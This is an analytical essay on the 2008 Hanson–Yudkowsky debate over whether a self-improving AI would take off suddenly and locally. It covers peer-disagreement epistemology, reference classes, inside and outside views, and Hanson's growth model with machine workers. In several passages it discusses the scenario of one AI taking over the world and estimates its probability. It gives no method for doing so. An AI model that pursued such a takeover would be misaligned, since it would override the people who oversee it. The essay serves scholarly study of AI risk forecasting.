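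The requirement still lets you dismiss some answers. If your friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can stay with $43 because you have also compared her figure with the total. That check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she has evidently not made it. You are relying on a difference between your methods, which you could have recognized as important before the bill arrived. Confidence alone would not be enough, as Christensen shows with a lottery in which people add three numbers on a ticket to find out whether it has won. You add the numbers on your friend's ticket and conclude that it has lost, but she adds them and concludes that it has won. Although the odds against her were a million to one, you should now take her claim seriously, because either of you could have made a mistake in the addition.

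Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a precise form of conciliation called the *equal weight view*. Before you work through a question, you can estimate how likely you are to be right if you and an adviser disagree. If you then do disagree, you should keep to that estimate. With a peer, it is 50%. Elga argues that favouring yourself more than this leads to absurdity. Suppose you and an equally good judge watch a long series of horse races, and you decide that whenever you disagree, you are 70% likely to be right. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right about seventy times, and you would conclude that you were the better judge without having learned the result of a single race.

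### A case that is harder to settle

The restaurant case is easy because the friends have a long record of checked answers and the size of the bill has little bearing on other questions. Elga contrasts it with a dispute between Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann tries to set aside her reasoning about abortion and asks how likely Beth is to be right. But they have also argued about whether human beings have souls, whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so even without relying on her views about abortion, she doubts that Beth would judge it correctly. She does not consider Beth a peer, and on Elga's view she may keep her opinion.

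This answers a common complaint about conciliation, that it would force people to suspend judgement on almost everything controversial. But the answer seems too easy, because Beth can reason about Ann in the same way, and each can then stay confident without any evidence from outside their quarrel that her own judgement is better. Ann set aside only her reasoning about abortion. If she also had to set aside the related questions on which she and Beth disagree, she could compare only how intelligent, careful and well informed they are in general, and on those measures they may be equals. The independence requirement therefore gives opposite results depending on how much Ann has to set aside. The restaurant case cannot show how much that should be, because the friends have no related disputes.

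### The case for holding steady

Another objection is that conciliation throws away the evidence the two people started with. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) imagines two peers who study the same material and give a hypothesis probabilities of 80% and 20%, when the material supports 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, even though one judged the evidence correctly and the other badly misread it. In another example, the evidence supports 30%, but the peers arrive at 70% and 90%. They split the difference at 80%, which is the reasonable opinion for both on the equal weight view.

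Kelly prefers what he calls the *total evidence view*, on which a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and what each person concluded from it. He allows that someone who judged the evidence correctly might still have to change their opinion a little. On his earlier view, as Christensen describes it, such a person could keep their opinion.

Christensen agrees that the two people are not in exactly the same position. If neither changes their view, both have ignored a warning, and one has also misread the evidence. But he thinks the warning matters even to the person who was right. He describes a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that someone has given her a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She must have someone check the dose, even if she is in the unaffected 1%.

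Kelly's view is a good standard for an onlooker who knows what the evidence supports. It helps the people in the dispute much less, since each believes they have read the evidence correctly. *More Hope for Conciliationism* describes the resulting bind, in which people seem to be ignoring part of their total evidence whether they revise their opinion or keep it.

Konigsberg (2012), in *The Real Problem of Disagreement*, thinks philosophers have overlooked the difficulty of first deciding whether a particular disagreement calls for any revision at all. Suppose you know that 80% of your predictions come true. When you make the next one, you can judge whether it belongs with the 80% or the 20% only by how convincing your reasons seem. But the record was supposed to correct your sense of what is convincing. This probably explains why people who accept conciliation in theory so rarely practise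 it. It is a poor excuse, though, because the predictions that failed presumably seemed convincing too, so the 80% already measures how often you are right when you feel convinced.

Conciliation also creates a problem when the dispute is about conciliation itself. If someone who believes in it meets a peer who does not, her own principle requires her to become less sure of it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, makes an exception for this case, so that people move towards their peers' views on many subjects but not on how to handle disagreement. Christensen applies conciliation even here, writing that he ought to be less confident in his own paper if half of his careful readers remained unconvinced and nothing independent of his arguments suggested that the error was theirs.

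### Can the same evidence support two answers?

Someone might also refuse to move because they think both opinions are reasonable. Suppose you give a hypothesis 70%, a peer gives it slightly less, and you each accept that the other's figure is a perfectly rational response to the evidence. Kelly sees no reason why either of you should change. He argues that a defender of equal weight can rule out such cases only by accepting the *uniqueness thesis*, which holds that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence in a claim. The opposing view is *permissivism*. Kelly points out that, in Bayesian terms, uniqueness means that there is only one rational prior. So the philosophers' argument about permissivism is largely the same as the economists' argument about common priors.

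Christensen tests permissivism with two doctors who have examined the same patient. One puts 65% on theory A and 35% on theory B because he gives more weight to simplicity. His colleague puts 35% on A and 65% on B because she gives more weight to fit with the data. If A is true, the patient's best chance is an excruciatingly painful treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor would be wrong to say that his colleague's opinion is as well supported as his own, but that he will prescribe the treatment because he happens to favour A. He should either decide that she is weighing the evidence badly or move towards her view. Even if there is a range of reasonable answers, two people who are far apart should suspect that at least one of them is outside it.

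Reasonable estimates of the probability of an event as unprecedented as a sudden local takeoff might well range from 1% to 10%. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's estimates would then both be reasonable, but anyone deciding how much effort to devote to the risk would still have to choose which one to act on.

### Are most disagreements dishonest?

Hanson came to the debate with a less charitable theory. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Cowen and Hanson concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest. They meant that people break standards of rationality to which they hold others, not that people lie about their opinions. They thanked Yudkowsky for his comments on the paper, so both debaters probably knew the argument years before 2008.

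Cowen and Hanson start by observing that people disapprove of self-favouring beliefs. People complain about the judge who stays on a case in which he has an interest, and about the school administrator who thinks his own son deserves the prize. Yet most people hold such beliefs about themselves. Cowen and Hanson cite one survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

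A general belief that you reason better than other people is enough to produce endless disputes. Human DNA could not encode a detailed opinion on every subject people argue about, but it could encode that one belief. People then form different first impressions because of accidents such as their mood or how someone first presented the question, and they each trust their own.

Cowen and Hanson illustrate the problem with this using two hypothetical people, John and Mary. John believes that he reasons better than Mary, but admits that if he had been Mary, he would have thought that Mary reasoned better. His ranking therefore depends on which of them he happens to be, not on their intelligence, education or experience. Cowen and Hanson think people keep such beliefs because self-confidence is useful and because anyone in a dispute can blame the other person. Several academics told them that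 trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or destroy their identity.

They also tried to estimate how many people are free of this fault. They call someone *meta-rational* if he honestly seeks the truth, understands the theory of disagreement and does not favour himself. Two such people should recognize each other after a long conversation and then stop having disagreements of this kind. If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational and each person has C long conversations, the number of pairs who reach this point is about

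f² × C × N / 2

If one in ten thousand of two billion people were meta-rational, and each person had a hundred conversations, there should be a thousand pairs of meta-rational people who have talked to each other. Cowen and Hanson knew of none, except possibly among cult members or devoted fans. They concluded that meta-rational people must be extremely rare, unless they cannot recognize each other, and that nobody has much reason to think he is one.

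This calculation is weaker than it looks. A thousand pairs is two thousand people, or one in a million, and two economists could easily have met none of them. The charge of hypocrisy is also questionable. People criticize the judge because he stands to gain from a particular result, and they may not object in the same way to someone who trusts an argument he has examined carefully. The surveys are good evidence that people overrate themselves, but much weaker evidence of which standards they apply to others.

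Christensen offers a more innocent explanation for some cases in which people favour their own judgement. You usually know how long you have thought about a question and whether you were tired or distracted, but you often do not know this about the other person. That can be an impartial reason to give your own answer more weight. The reason is much stronger in a brief disagreement with a stranger than after five weeks of posts, when each writer has seen how much effort the other has made.

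The economist Bryan Caplan supplied a small example of the behaviour that Cowen and Hanson describe. Writing at Econlib (2007), he complained that the philosophers at a conference seemed untroubled when they failed to persuade their peers. Readers asked whether the philosophers' disagreement had made him any less confident. One reader defended him, saying he should have become less confident only if he met more disagreement than he expected. That is a fair defence for someone who has already lowered his confidence to allow for the opposition he knows about. Hanson and Yudkowsky could use it too, since they knew each other's opinions before the debate began. It might explain why they changed their minds so little in 2008, but they would still have to explain why they were so far apart after allowing for each other's views.

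### Were Hanson and Yudkowsky peers?

Neither man could easily settle the matter by pointing to his qualifications, because judging how fast and concentrated a takeoff would be requires evidence and techniques from several fields. Ballantyne and Dunning call such questions "hybridized" in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne warns that experts are often unreliable outside their own field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted the health benefits of vitamin C against the opinion of medical experts.

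Both debaters were outsiders on part of the question, since Hanson had left AI research fifteen years earlier and Yudkowsky was new to the economics of growth. On Elga's view, a person can trust an adviser more on some subjects than on others. Yudkowsky could have given Hanson's opinion more weight on how quickly knowledge leaks between competing firms, and less on how minds work. This would have done little to resolve their disagreement, because they also disagreed about which field the main question belonged to. A person would see little use for an economist's opinion on that question unless they thought a self-improving AI would behave much like an innovative firm.

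Hanson tried to break the tie by appealing to other people. On the same day as the coin example, he wrote that the rate of growth Yudkowsky expected was far beyond what the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would estimate. This kind of evidence meets the independence requirement, since it does not depend on Hanson's own reasoning about takeoff. But he cited no survey, and the specialists would have been trespassing as well, because most people in each field knew little about the other. Their opinions would also count for less if they had never considered Yudkowsky's argument.

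*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later assessment of Yudkowsky's record, has the opposite weakness. It argues that being very confident of a fast takeoff in the early or mid-2000s was unreasonable because the arguments for it had significant gaps. Hanson could not have used this as a neutral reason to discount Yudkowsky's judgement, because whether the arguments had gaps was part of their dispute. The post also mentions that a number of people became significantly more sympathetic to slow takeoff after others published arguments for it. This evidence is more independent, but Hanson did not have it in 2008.

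If Hanson and Yudkowsky had set aside everything they disagreed about, they would have had little reason to doubt that they were near-peers, and conciliation would have required both to move a long way. Starting from Hanson's figures of 1% and 10%, they would have met at 5.5% by averaging the probabilities, or at about 3% by taking the midpoint on a scale where equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts. If they had to set aside only the question of takeoff itself, as Ann did with abortion, neither had to move much, because each thought the other was wrong about related questions. For example, Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on a mind's architecture. Hanson had objected the day before that the human brain's flaws don't show how much architecture contributes compared with what a mind has learned.

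They also disagreed about method. Each thought the other was describing the future in the wrong terms, which gave him a reason to discount almost any argument the other could make.

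## Choosing abstractions: what counts as similar and what counts as tested

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different forecasts from the same history because they disagreed about which parts of it resembled the arrival of AI. This was apparent early on, when Hanson found nothing important to dispute in *The First World Takeover* (2008), Yudkowsky's history of the universe up to the origin of life. Yudkowsky answered that he had expected Hanson to object to his interpretation or emphasis, not his history. Hanson jokingly declined to argue about emphasis.

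In Yudkowsky's telling, stars formed for billions of years without anything accumulating, because a star that burned longer had no effect on how the next one formed. Then a molecule that could copy itself appeared. He supposed that chance would produce this molecule with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and that it then made ten billion copies. Someone looking at random would then be ten billion times more likely to find one. Yudkowsky cared more about the copying errors than the number of copies. Some faulty copies were better at copying themselves, which began a search through possible designs where before there had been only chance. He concluded that nobody could have predicted life by extending earlier trends, and that a handful of atoms in one place had shaped the future of everything else.

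Hanson could believe all of this and still think that farming was a better guide to AI than the first replicator.

### What a hammer resembles

An *abstraction* is a way of describing things that keeps some features and drops the rest, which determines what counts as similar. Hanson explained the idea in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, posted the same day, by listing ways to think about a hammer. How hard it hits depends on its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy it loses in recoil. Its length and conductivity matter to someone deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. Its volume and mass determine how easy it is to carry in a tool kit, while its texture and colour determine how it would look on a wall. A decorator could therefore treat a mask with the same texture and colour as similar to the hammer, but that similarity would not help a carpenter packing a bag.

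Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's habit of contrasting "surface" analogies with deeper causal reasoning. He argued that features are only relevant or irrelevant to a purpose, not deep or shallow in themselves. That seems right, but it settles less than he hoped. People know which features of a hammer matter because they have used hammers. In 2008 nobody had such experience with machines that redesign themselves, so Hanson had to get his list of relevant features elsewhere.

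### The series of growth jumps

Hanson took it from the study of economic growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, which he wrote for IEEE Spectrum a few months before the debate, he divided the past into eras of steady growth separated by sudden jumps to a much faster rate.

| Era | What grew | Approximate doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 37 million years | 16 |
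| Hunting | Human population | 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | Farming population and output | 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | World output | 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

The doubling time for brains comes from fitting sixteen doublings between about 600 million and 2 million years ago, an era Hanson considered more speculative than the others. Farmers multiplied about 250 times as fast as hunters, and industry then sped up growth by another factor of 60.

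If the next jump is similar in size to the last two, a world economy that doubles every fifteen years would start doubling every three weeks to three months. Hanson's article gives a range of a month to a week, but that would take a speed-up of roughly 180 to 780 times, and most of that range is above the larger of the last two jumps. The timing is even less certain. If each era lasts about as many doublings as the hunting and farming eras did, the next jump is already overdue. If the industrial era lasts for sixteen doublings, as the brain era did, Hanson expected the jump by around 2075, but six more doublings of fifteen years each would take until nearly 2100.

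When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the pattern failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at 25% to 50%. He gave less than a 1% chance to a sudden takeover by one AI, which would presumably be one way for the pattern to break. Together, these estimates imply that if the pattern did break, there was less than a 2% to 4% chance that it would break in Yudkowsky's way. Hanson's confidence that it wouldn't must have come from the rest of his economics, because the series of jumps cannot justify it.

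### Where the category comes from

Yudkowsky replied the next day, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, that an abstraction is never neutral, because choosing one means choosing which things to group together when making predictions. To use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was, he wrote, "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He wanted to know why Hanson had drawn the boundary where he did.

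Yudkowsky thought the hammer examples did not help because they relied on boundaries people had drawn long before. Everyone already knows not to hold conducting objects up in a storm and only has to check whether a hammer conducts. The tool kit was more revealing because Hanson had listed volume and mass but not shape, and a thin ten-foot pin has little volume or mass but would be very awkward to pack. People see the omission as soon as they picture themselves packing the bag, and they correct the abstraction by thinking about causes.

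Yudkowsky made the same contrast with the death of Socrates. You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it killed other people who drank it. You can also predict it from chemistry, by working out that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. The chemical prediction would work even if nobody had drunk hemlock before. Since nobody had built a self-improving AI, Yudkowsky wanted a prediction based on the underlying mechanism.

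But chemists also rely on similarity when they trust that the molecules in Socrates will behave like the molecules in their laboratories. Yudkowsky accepted this, and wrote that causal models can predict something new as long as it consists of sufficiently similar parts in a new arrangement. The method is therefore only as good as a person's knowledge of the parts. Chemists knew a great deal about organic molecules in 2008, but Yudkowsky had little comparable evidence about the behavior of his main building block, *optimization*, which is the ability to hit very small targets in a huge space of possibilities.

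Hanson's category had a different weakness. He had chosen its events by their result, a lasting rise in the growth rate, and Yudkowsky asked whether he really wanted to rest his case on that. Hanson answered that the events also had other things in common. In each, a largely self-contained system gained overall capability, its capacity depended mainly on knowledge, and a new channel of feedback sped up its growth. These similarities are good reasons to expect AI to accelerate the world economy, as both men did, but much weaker reasons to expect the gains from AI to be widely shared, which was the point in dispute.

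### Inside and outside views

This exchange grew out of an older argument about forecasting. Someone taking the *outside view* forecasts a case from how a class of similar past cases turned out, while someone taking the *inside view* reasons through the case's own causes. The terms come from a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, which Hanson quoted at length in his 2007 post "Beware the Inside View" (later collected in *Our Thinking*).

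The outside view has a strong record on ordinary plans. Kahneman recalled in McKinsey Quarterly that, while on a team writing a curriculum, he asked his colleague Seymour how similar teams had fared. Seymour estimated that 40% had failed and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team had not known these odds, though Seymour could estimate them when asked. *Planning Fallacy* describes a study by Buehler and colleagues in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they said they usually had in the past.

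Hanson's more everyday example was a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he became convinced that he had ruled out every place a piece could go, and he was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing or came from another box. He told himself that this was unlikely in any puzzle and carried on. In the end, one piece was missing and there were no extras.

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for jigsaws and essays, but in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue he posted in June 2008, he complained that people apply it too widely. He has Plato argue that death is to life as sleep is to waking, so the dead must return to life and our souls live on in Hades. When his opponent Phaecrinon points out that death and sleep are different things, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a project manager who insists that his project is special. Phaecrinon then asks why life is not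 more like a candle, which burns down and does not light again the next day. Plato can only reply that the similarity to sleep is self-evident.

In *The Weak Inside View*, published in November, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted problems into three kinds. Engineers who know every part precisely can use a *strong inside view*, for example to plot the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one. The outside view is best for tasks such as writing textbooks, where there are many causally similar cases and the people involved tend to be too optimistic. For something new, whose underlying causes differ from those of earlier cases, he recommended a *weak inside view*, which means picturing the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side. Yudkowsky was willing to say that chips would improve faster if chip designers thought a million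 times faster, but not how much faster.

Hanson thought he had been misread. He answered that he had never meant outside views to win automatically, only to get as much attention as inside ones, and that he saw no sharp boundary beyond which comparisons between different things stop being useful. He also argued that anyone who prefers the inside view for a certain kind of problem needs a reason to think it works better there, and that the most useful reasons will come from how the two methods have done on comparable problems, which is itself an outside view. Plato makes the same argument in Yudkowsky's dialogue when he says that we trust engineers' calculations because of their record. By this standard the weak inside view had little support in 2008, because Yudkowsky could not recall a historical case in which it had clashed with the extrapolation of a trend, so that one could see which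 did better.

### How the class changes the number

A forecaster who takes the outside view still has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases to count. *The Outside View isn't magic* notes that even someone estimating how long a project will take must first find the right category of projects, perhaps those with a similar budget, team size or objective. For AI, the possible reference classes differ much more from one another. Yudkowsky used the phrase "reference class tennis" for an exchange in which two people keep answering each other's comparisons with different ones.

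A calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the question is whether self-improving AI will bring a large and lasting jump in the pace of change. A simple rule that goes back to Laplace says that if something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

In 2013 Hanson wrote that many dozens of factors had become more or less important to growth over the last few million years, but that there had been only three large, lasting increases in the overall growth rate. Yudkowsky thought the main precedents were the origin of natural selection and the arrival of human intelligence. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) also mentions an online commenter who put the whole subject in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a 0% success rate. The totals of 60 and 100 below are invented for illustration.

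| AI counts as one more | Record | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Factor that affects growth | 3 of 60 | 6% |
| Change in the basic process of optimization | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Belief that a new world is coming | 0 of 100 | 1% |

The odds implied by the highest of these forecasts are about three hundred times those implied by the lowest. Hanson's 1% and Yudkowsky's 10% for a sudden local takeover differed by only a factor of eleven in odds, so choosing different reference classes could easily produce their whole disagreement, even if they agreed about what happened in the past.

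Neither man would have accepted his row as it stands. Hanson used his record only as a weak starting point, which he would adjust if growth theory gave special reason to think that self-redesign was a powerful factor. Yudkowsky compared AI with the origin of life to convey the size of the event, and denied that anyone could extrapolate from the comparison. In his 2013 report he rejected counting cases altogether. He argued that some kinds of progress have been exponential and others much slower, but that their growth curves were not random draws from a common pool, and AI's will not be either. In his view, each curve reflects the causes at work in that case, and a good theory should explain all the curves together.

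Philosophers call the general difficulty the *reference class problem*. A sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs among the sixty-year-olds, the smokers and the marathon runners, and these groups have different death rates. People who define probability as frequency clearly face this problem, since they must say which frequency they mean. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability has its own version, including the subjective one, which treats a probability as a person's degree of confidence. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor who says that her probability is just her confidence about this patient still has to decide which facts about other patients should constrain it.

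So Yudkowsky still had this problem even if he declined to name a reference class. If he was more than 10% confident in a local takeover, he needed a reason for that figure, and his reasons also came from treating AI as similar to something. People who take the outside view cannot claim to be only reporting the data, because they have to choose which class to use.

### Testing ideas nearby

Hanson preferred to choose abstractions that had already proved useful. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, posted on 3 December, he argued that new theories and categories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on subjects they know well and then apply the ones that pass to remote subjects.

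Companies often asked Hanson whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on questions with many similar forecasts, quick answers and rival methods to compare. Similarly, an astronomer who proposes a new kind of matter to explain vast voids in distant space should ask where to find or make some of it nearby. Hanson called ideas *vetted* when a research community had long tested them against many cases. He thought the abstractions of growth economics qualified, since thousands of researchers had spent decades using them to understand other growing systems. Yudkowsky had developed his own abstractions, which few other people had applied.

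Yudkowsky asked whether an observer following Hanson's rule could have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas that had been tested before there were any humans. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and that some observers might well not have had enough to do a decent job. Yudkowsky thought AI would be an event of just this kind, so Hanson was conceding that his rule might give no good guidance in the case they were arguing about. He could fairly reply that no other rule would have worked either, since a lack of vetted ideas does not make unvetted ones reliable.

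Hanson restated his position in *Foom Debate, Again* in February 2013, after Yudkowsky accused him of treating the farming and industrial revolutions as the "one true analogy". He denied that any law forced the next jump to resemble the earlier ones. He called the historical record a useful but weak guide and drew three lessons from it: such jumps are very rare, better ways of sharing innovations seem to have caused them, and each has spread its gains more equally than the one before. He granted that the ability to redesign one's own mind would be a new factor and might matter. He also accepted that a new problem may need some new concepts, but he did not think this justified largely ignoring the old ones.

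The lesson about equal gains bears most directly on whether a takeoff would be local, but it has the weakest support. Three events can fall in six orders, so they would run from least to most equal one time in six by chance. Hanson's claim that innovations spread more easily in each era than in the last gives the trend some support, because gains should then spread more too. But Yudkowsky expected AIs with different designs to find sharing harder than people do, and three earlier transitions among humans and their ancestors provide little evidence about that.

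### Several stories that fit the same data

The day after Hanson stated his rule, Yudkowsky answered it in *Underconstrained Abstractions*. He argued that past data can agree with an abstraction without supporting it over its rivals, because several abstractions may fit the data equally well. He called this *underconstraint*.

His main example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months to two years. This progress could depend on time, with chips improving as the years pass. It could also depend on money, since chip makers' spending on research and factories has grown exponentially too, or on thought, with chips improving as human researchers, thinking at human speed, work on the problem. As long as the researchers are human and spending follows its usual course, all three readings fit the same graph.

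The two readings of Moore's Law give different predictions once the researchers themselves run on chips. If progress depends on the calendar, chips double in power twice over the next 36 months and end up four times as powerful. If it depends on thought, the first doubling takes eighteen months and makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on, until the formula gives infinite power at 36 months. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky treated this as a caricature, because real chips would run into physical limits and the curve might change shape long before then, but he still thought that faster researchers would speed up progress. Minds running a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. He found it incredible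 that they would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. This is a good argument against the calendar reading, but it doesn't establish how fast progress would be or whether one group of fast minds would outrun all the others.

Yudkowsky made the same criticism of growth economics. Readers had pointed him to models in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. With 100 ideas to combine three at a time, there are 161,700 possible combinations, far more than anyone could explore, so in these models progress depends on the number of explorers. Yudkowsky objected that any theory with more ideas than people to pursue them would fit the evidence just as well. The forecast doesn't depend on the formula for combinations, so a good fit is no reason to believe the formula. Hanson asked whether the whole field was supposed to be useless because one influential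 model was unrealistic. He added that he had asked only for people to vet and validate abstractions, a lower standard than verifying them.

Yudkowsky was right that an abstraction can be underconstrained: decades of successful use may have tested only part of it, and the part needed for AI may be untested. But Hanson also had a point, because underconstraint doesn't show that a newer abstraction is better. Yudkowsky's own claims had the same problem. He argued that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on brain size, because human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. Hanson answered that this was far from enough to establish the claim. Yudkowsky also asked whether Hanson held his own models of machine intelligence to the vetting standard, but that question is more about Hanson's consistency than about the standard.

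Even when people agree on an abstraction, they may apply it in different ways. Yudkowsky gave the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the computing power of the human brain and used the trend in hardware to predict when machines would match it. His calculations implied that AI would arrive by about 2008. By then, computers were even more powerful than he had expected. His mistake was to assume that AI would arrive as soon as the hardware was powerful enough, which data on hardware could not have tested.

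### Where each rule goes wrong

Yudkowsky found a better historical case after the debate. In the 1970s many economists relied on the Phillips curve, which described a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The data behind it came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the curve shifted. The US then had high inflation and high unemployment together. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in the data may not hold when the causes that produced it change, a point now called the Lucas critique. He concluded that forecasters should model underlying factors that will stay the same, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them.

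This familiar, data-based abstraction did fail for the reason Yudkowsky gave, but the episode helps his side less than it first appears to. Lucas was an economist correcting other economists, which also fits Hanson's view that a research community is the right place to find and improve abstractions. The deeper model also dealt with preferences and expectations, which economists could study in ordinary markets, whereas Yudkowsky had no such setting in which to study minds that rewrite themselves.

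Yudkowsky pointed out that house prices, a more recent warning, had risen for a long time and then fallen without any great change in what drives them. Some standard financial models could not calculate what would happen if prices fell. Hanson could rightly object that wide use in an industry is not the same as vetting, but then anyone following his rule must check which conditions an idea has been tested under, as well as how many people have used it.

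Reasoning from causes can also fail. A commenter under *The Weak Inside View* wrote that people who had simply followed the graph of Moore's Law had done well, while those who bet on their own theories of faster or slower progress had "come to grief". His examples were Ted Nelson's hypertext project Xanadu and Star Bridge, a company that built what it called hypercomputers. The reply in the thread was that there was no systematic way to resolve this disagreement. Two failures chosen after the fact are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky had no reason to expect the graph to break while human engineers were still designing the chips. He had said that he would not bet against somebody who extended it from 2008 to 2015.

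Hanson's example, in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, was a firm whose business plan predicts slow sales followed by sudden, explosive growth. The firm has studied many mathematical models of demand and found that nearly all are either very slow or very fast. It argues that even if a fast model has only a 0.1% chance of being true, investors should put in a million dollars because they might make billions. If the possible return is two billion dollars, the expected value does favour investing. Most investors would rightly refuse, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, and the share of models that predict explosive growth is not evidence of how many firms achieve it.

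Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, and that he too expected the vast majority of AIs to go nowhere. His reply changes the question from whether a typical project would take off to whether any would. If a thousand independent projects each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. Hanson's base rate is therefore a strong reason to doubt any particular AI project, but a much weaker one to doubt that some project will eventually take off. The one-in-a-thousand figure is made up, though, and estimating the real odds would require knowing whether a runaway AI is possible at all, which no one can learn by counting business plans.

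### Is this a deep disagreement?

Some philosophers think that arguments of this kind cannot be resolved rationally. This view starts with Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985. He argues that ordinary arguments work because the people in them share many background beliefs, including beliefs about what would settle the matter. A disagreement is *deep* when it comes from a clash between the framework propositions that make up this background. Such disagreements, he wrote, "cannot be resolved through the use of argument". Nearly twenty years later, the *Introduction* to a journal issue on his paper still called his claims radical and shocking.

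An early reply to Fogelin came from Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic: No Cause for Alarm*. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agreed with Fogelin, against Lugg, that a disagreement can defy rational resolution, but thought that it could be about a single proposition rather than a whole system of beliefs. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, separates two reasons that Fogelin might have had for his pessimism. Framework principles may by their nature be beyond rational argument, or the two sides may have too little in common to argue from.

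Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on the history, probability theory, the outside view for ordinary plans and the strong inside view for rockets. Fogelin's picture of a missing shared background therefore does not fit them, but Davson-Galle's narrower one comes close. They differed over roughly one principle, which is how much weight to give an untested account of causes when the tested ideas come from a different kind of case. That principle affected nearly everything else, because it determined what each would accept as evidence. Hanson asked who had vetted the mechanism Yudkowsky offered, while Yudkowsky asked why Hanson's pattern, which economists had studied for decades, should survive a change in its causes.

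The principle could be tested against evidence. People could collect cases in which a well-tested pattern and a plausible causal story pointed in different directions, and count which had done better. The Phillips curve would count in favor of one method and perhaps Xanadu in favor of the other. But they would have to decide which cases were similar enough to AI to include, and Hanson and Yudkowsky would probably disagree about that for the same reasons as before. Nobody presented such a collection in the debate, though a large one might still help if one method did better under every reasonable way of choosing the cases.

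Yudkowsky thought there was a practical reason to argue about causes in the meantime. In his dialogue, Phaecrinon argues that two people with different "self-evident" reference classes have nothing further to say to each other, whereas people who describe what happens inside a process can at least dispute the same steps, and perhaps test them. The dialogue ends with Plato's reasonable objection that an argument that is easier to conduct may not be more accurate, and that the two people might only be "coming to agreement on folly".

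## The models behind the two forecasts

In "True Sources of Disagreement", posted on 8 December 2008, Yudkowsky tried to say what bothered him most about Hanson's forecasts. He wrote that they were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", which cost less than people but were no faster or smarter. He wanted to open the boxes and change what was inside. Hanson replied that any usable model leaves out nearly everything, and that people usually complain that the agents in economic models are not human enough.

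Yudkowsky and Hanson started from different *background models*. A background model is a person's picture of how a domain works before they look at the particular case. Each model also contained *hidden premises*, which are unstated assumptions that a conclusion depends on and that the person relying on them may not have noticed.

### Hanson's economy of cheaper workers

Hanson had written his model down as equations ten years earlier. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a standard model of economic growth and added machines that can do a person's job. Total output Y is

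Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers that help people work, and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%.

In the model, machine intelligence is part of labour, L = H + U, where H is work by humans and U is work by machines that can replace them. At first these machines cost too much to use, so U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers as fast as the economy can employ them, and wages fall as quickly as computer prices.

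The steady growth rate depends on how fast technology improves, how fast the labour force grows and how fast computers get cheaper:

growth = (a + α × h + γ × c) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1% a year (a), that the human population grows by 1.5% a year (h), and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year (c). With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. When machines take over all the work, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ, because the supply of workers now depends on the price of computers instead of the birth rate. The economy then grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs that only a human can do, α falls only to 0.05 and the economy doubles every 27 months.

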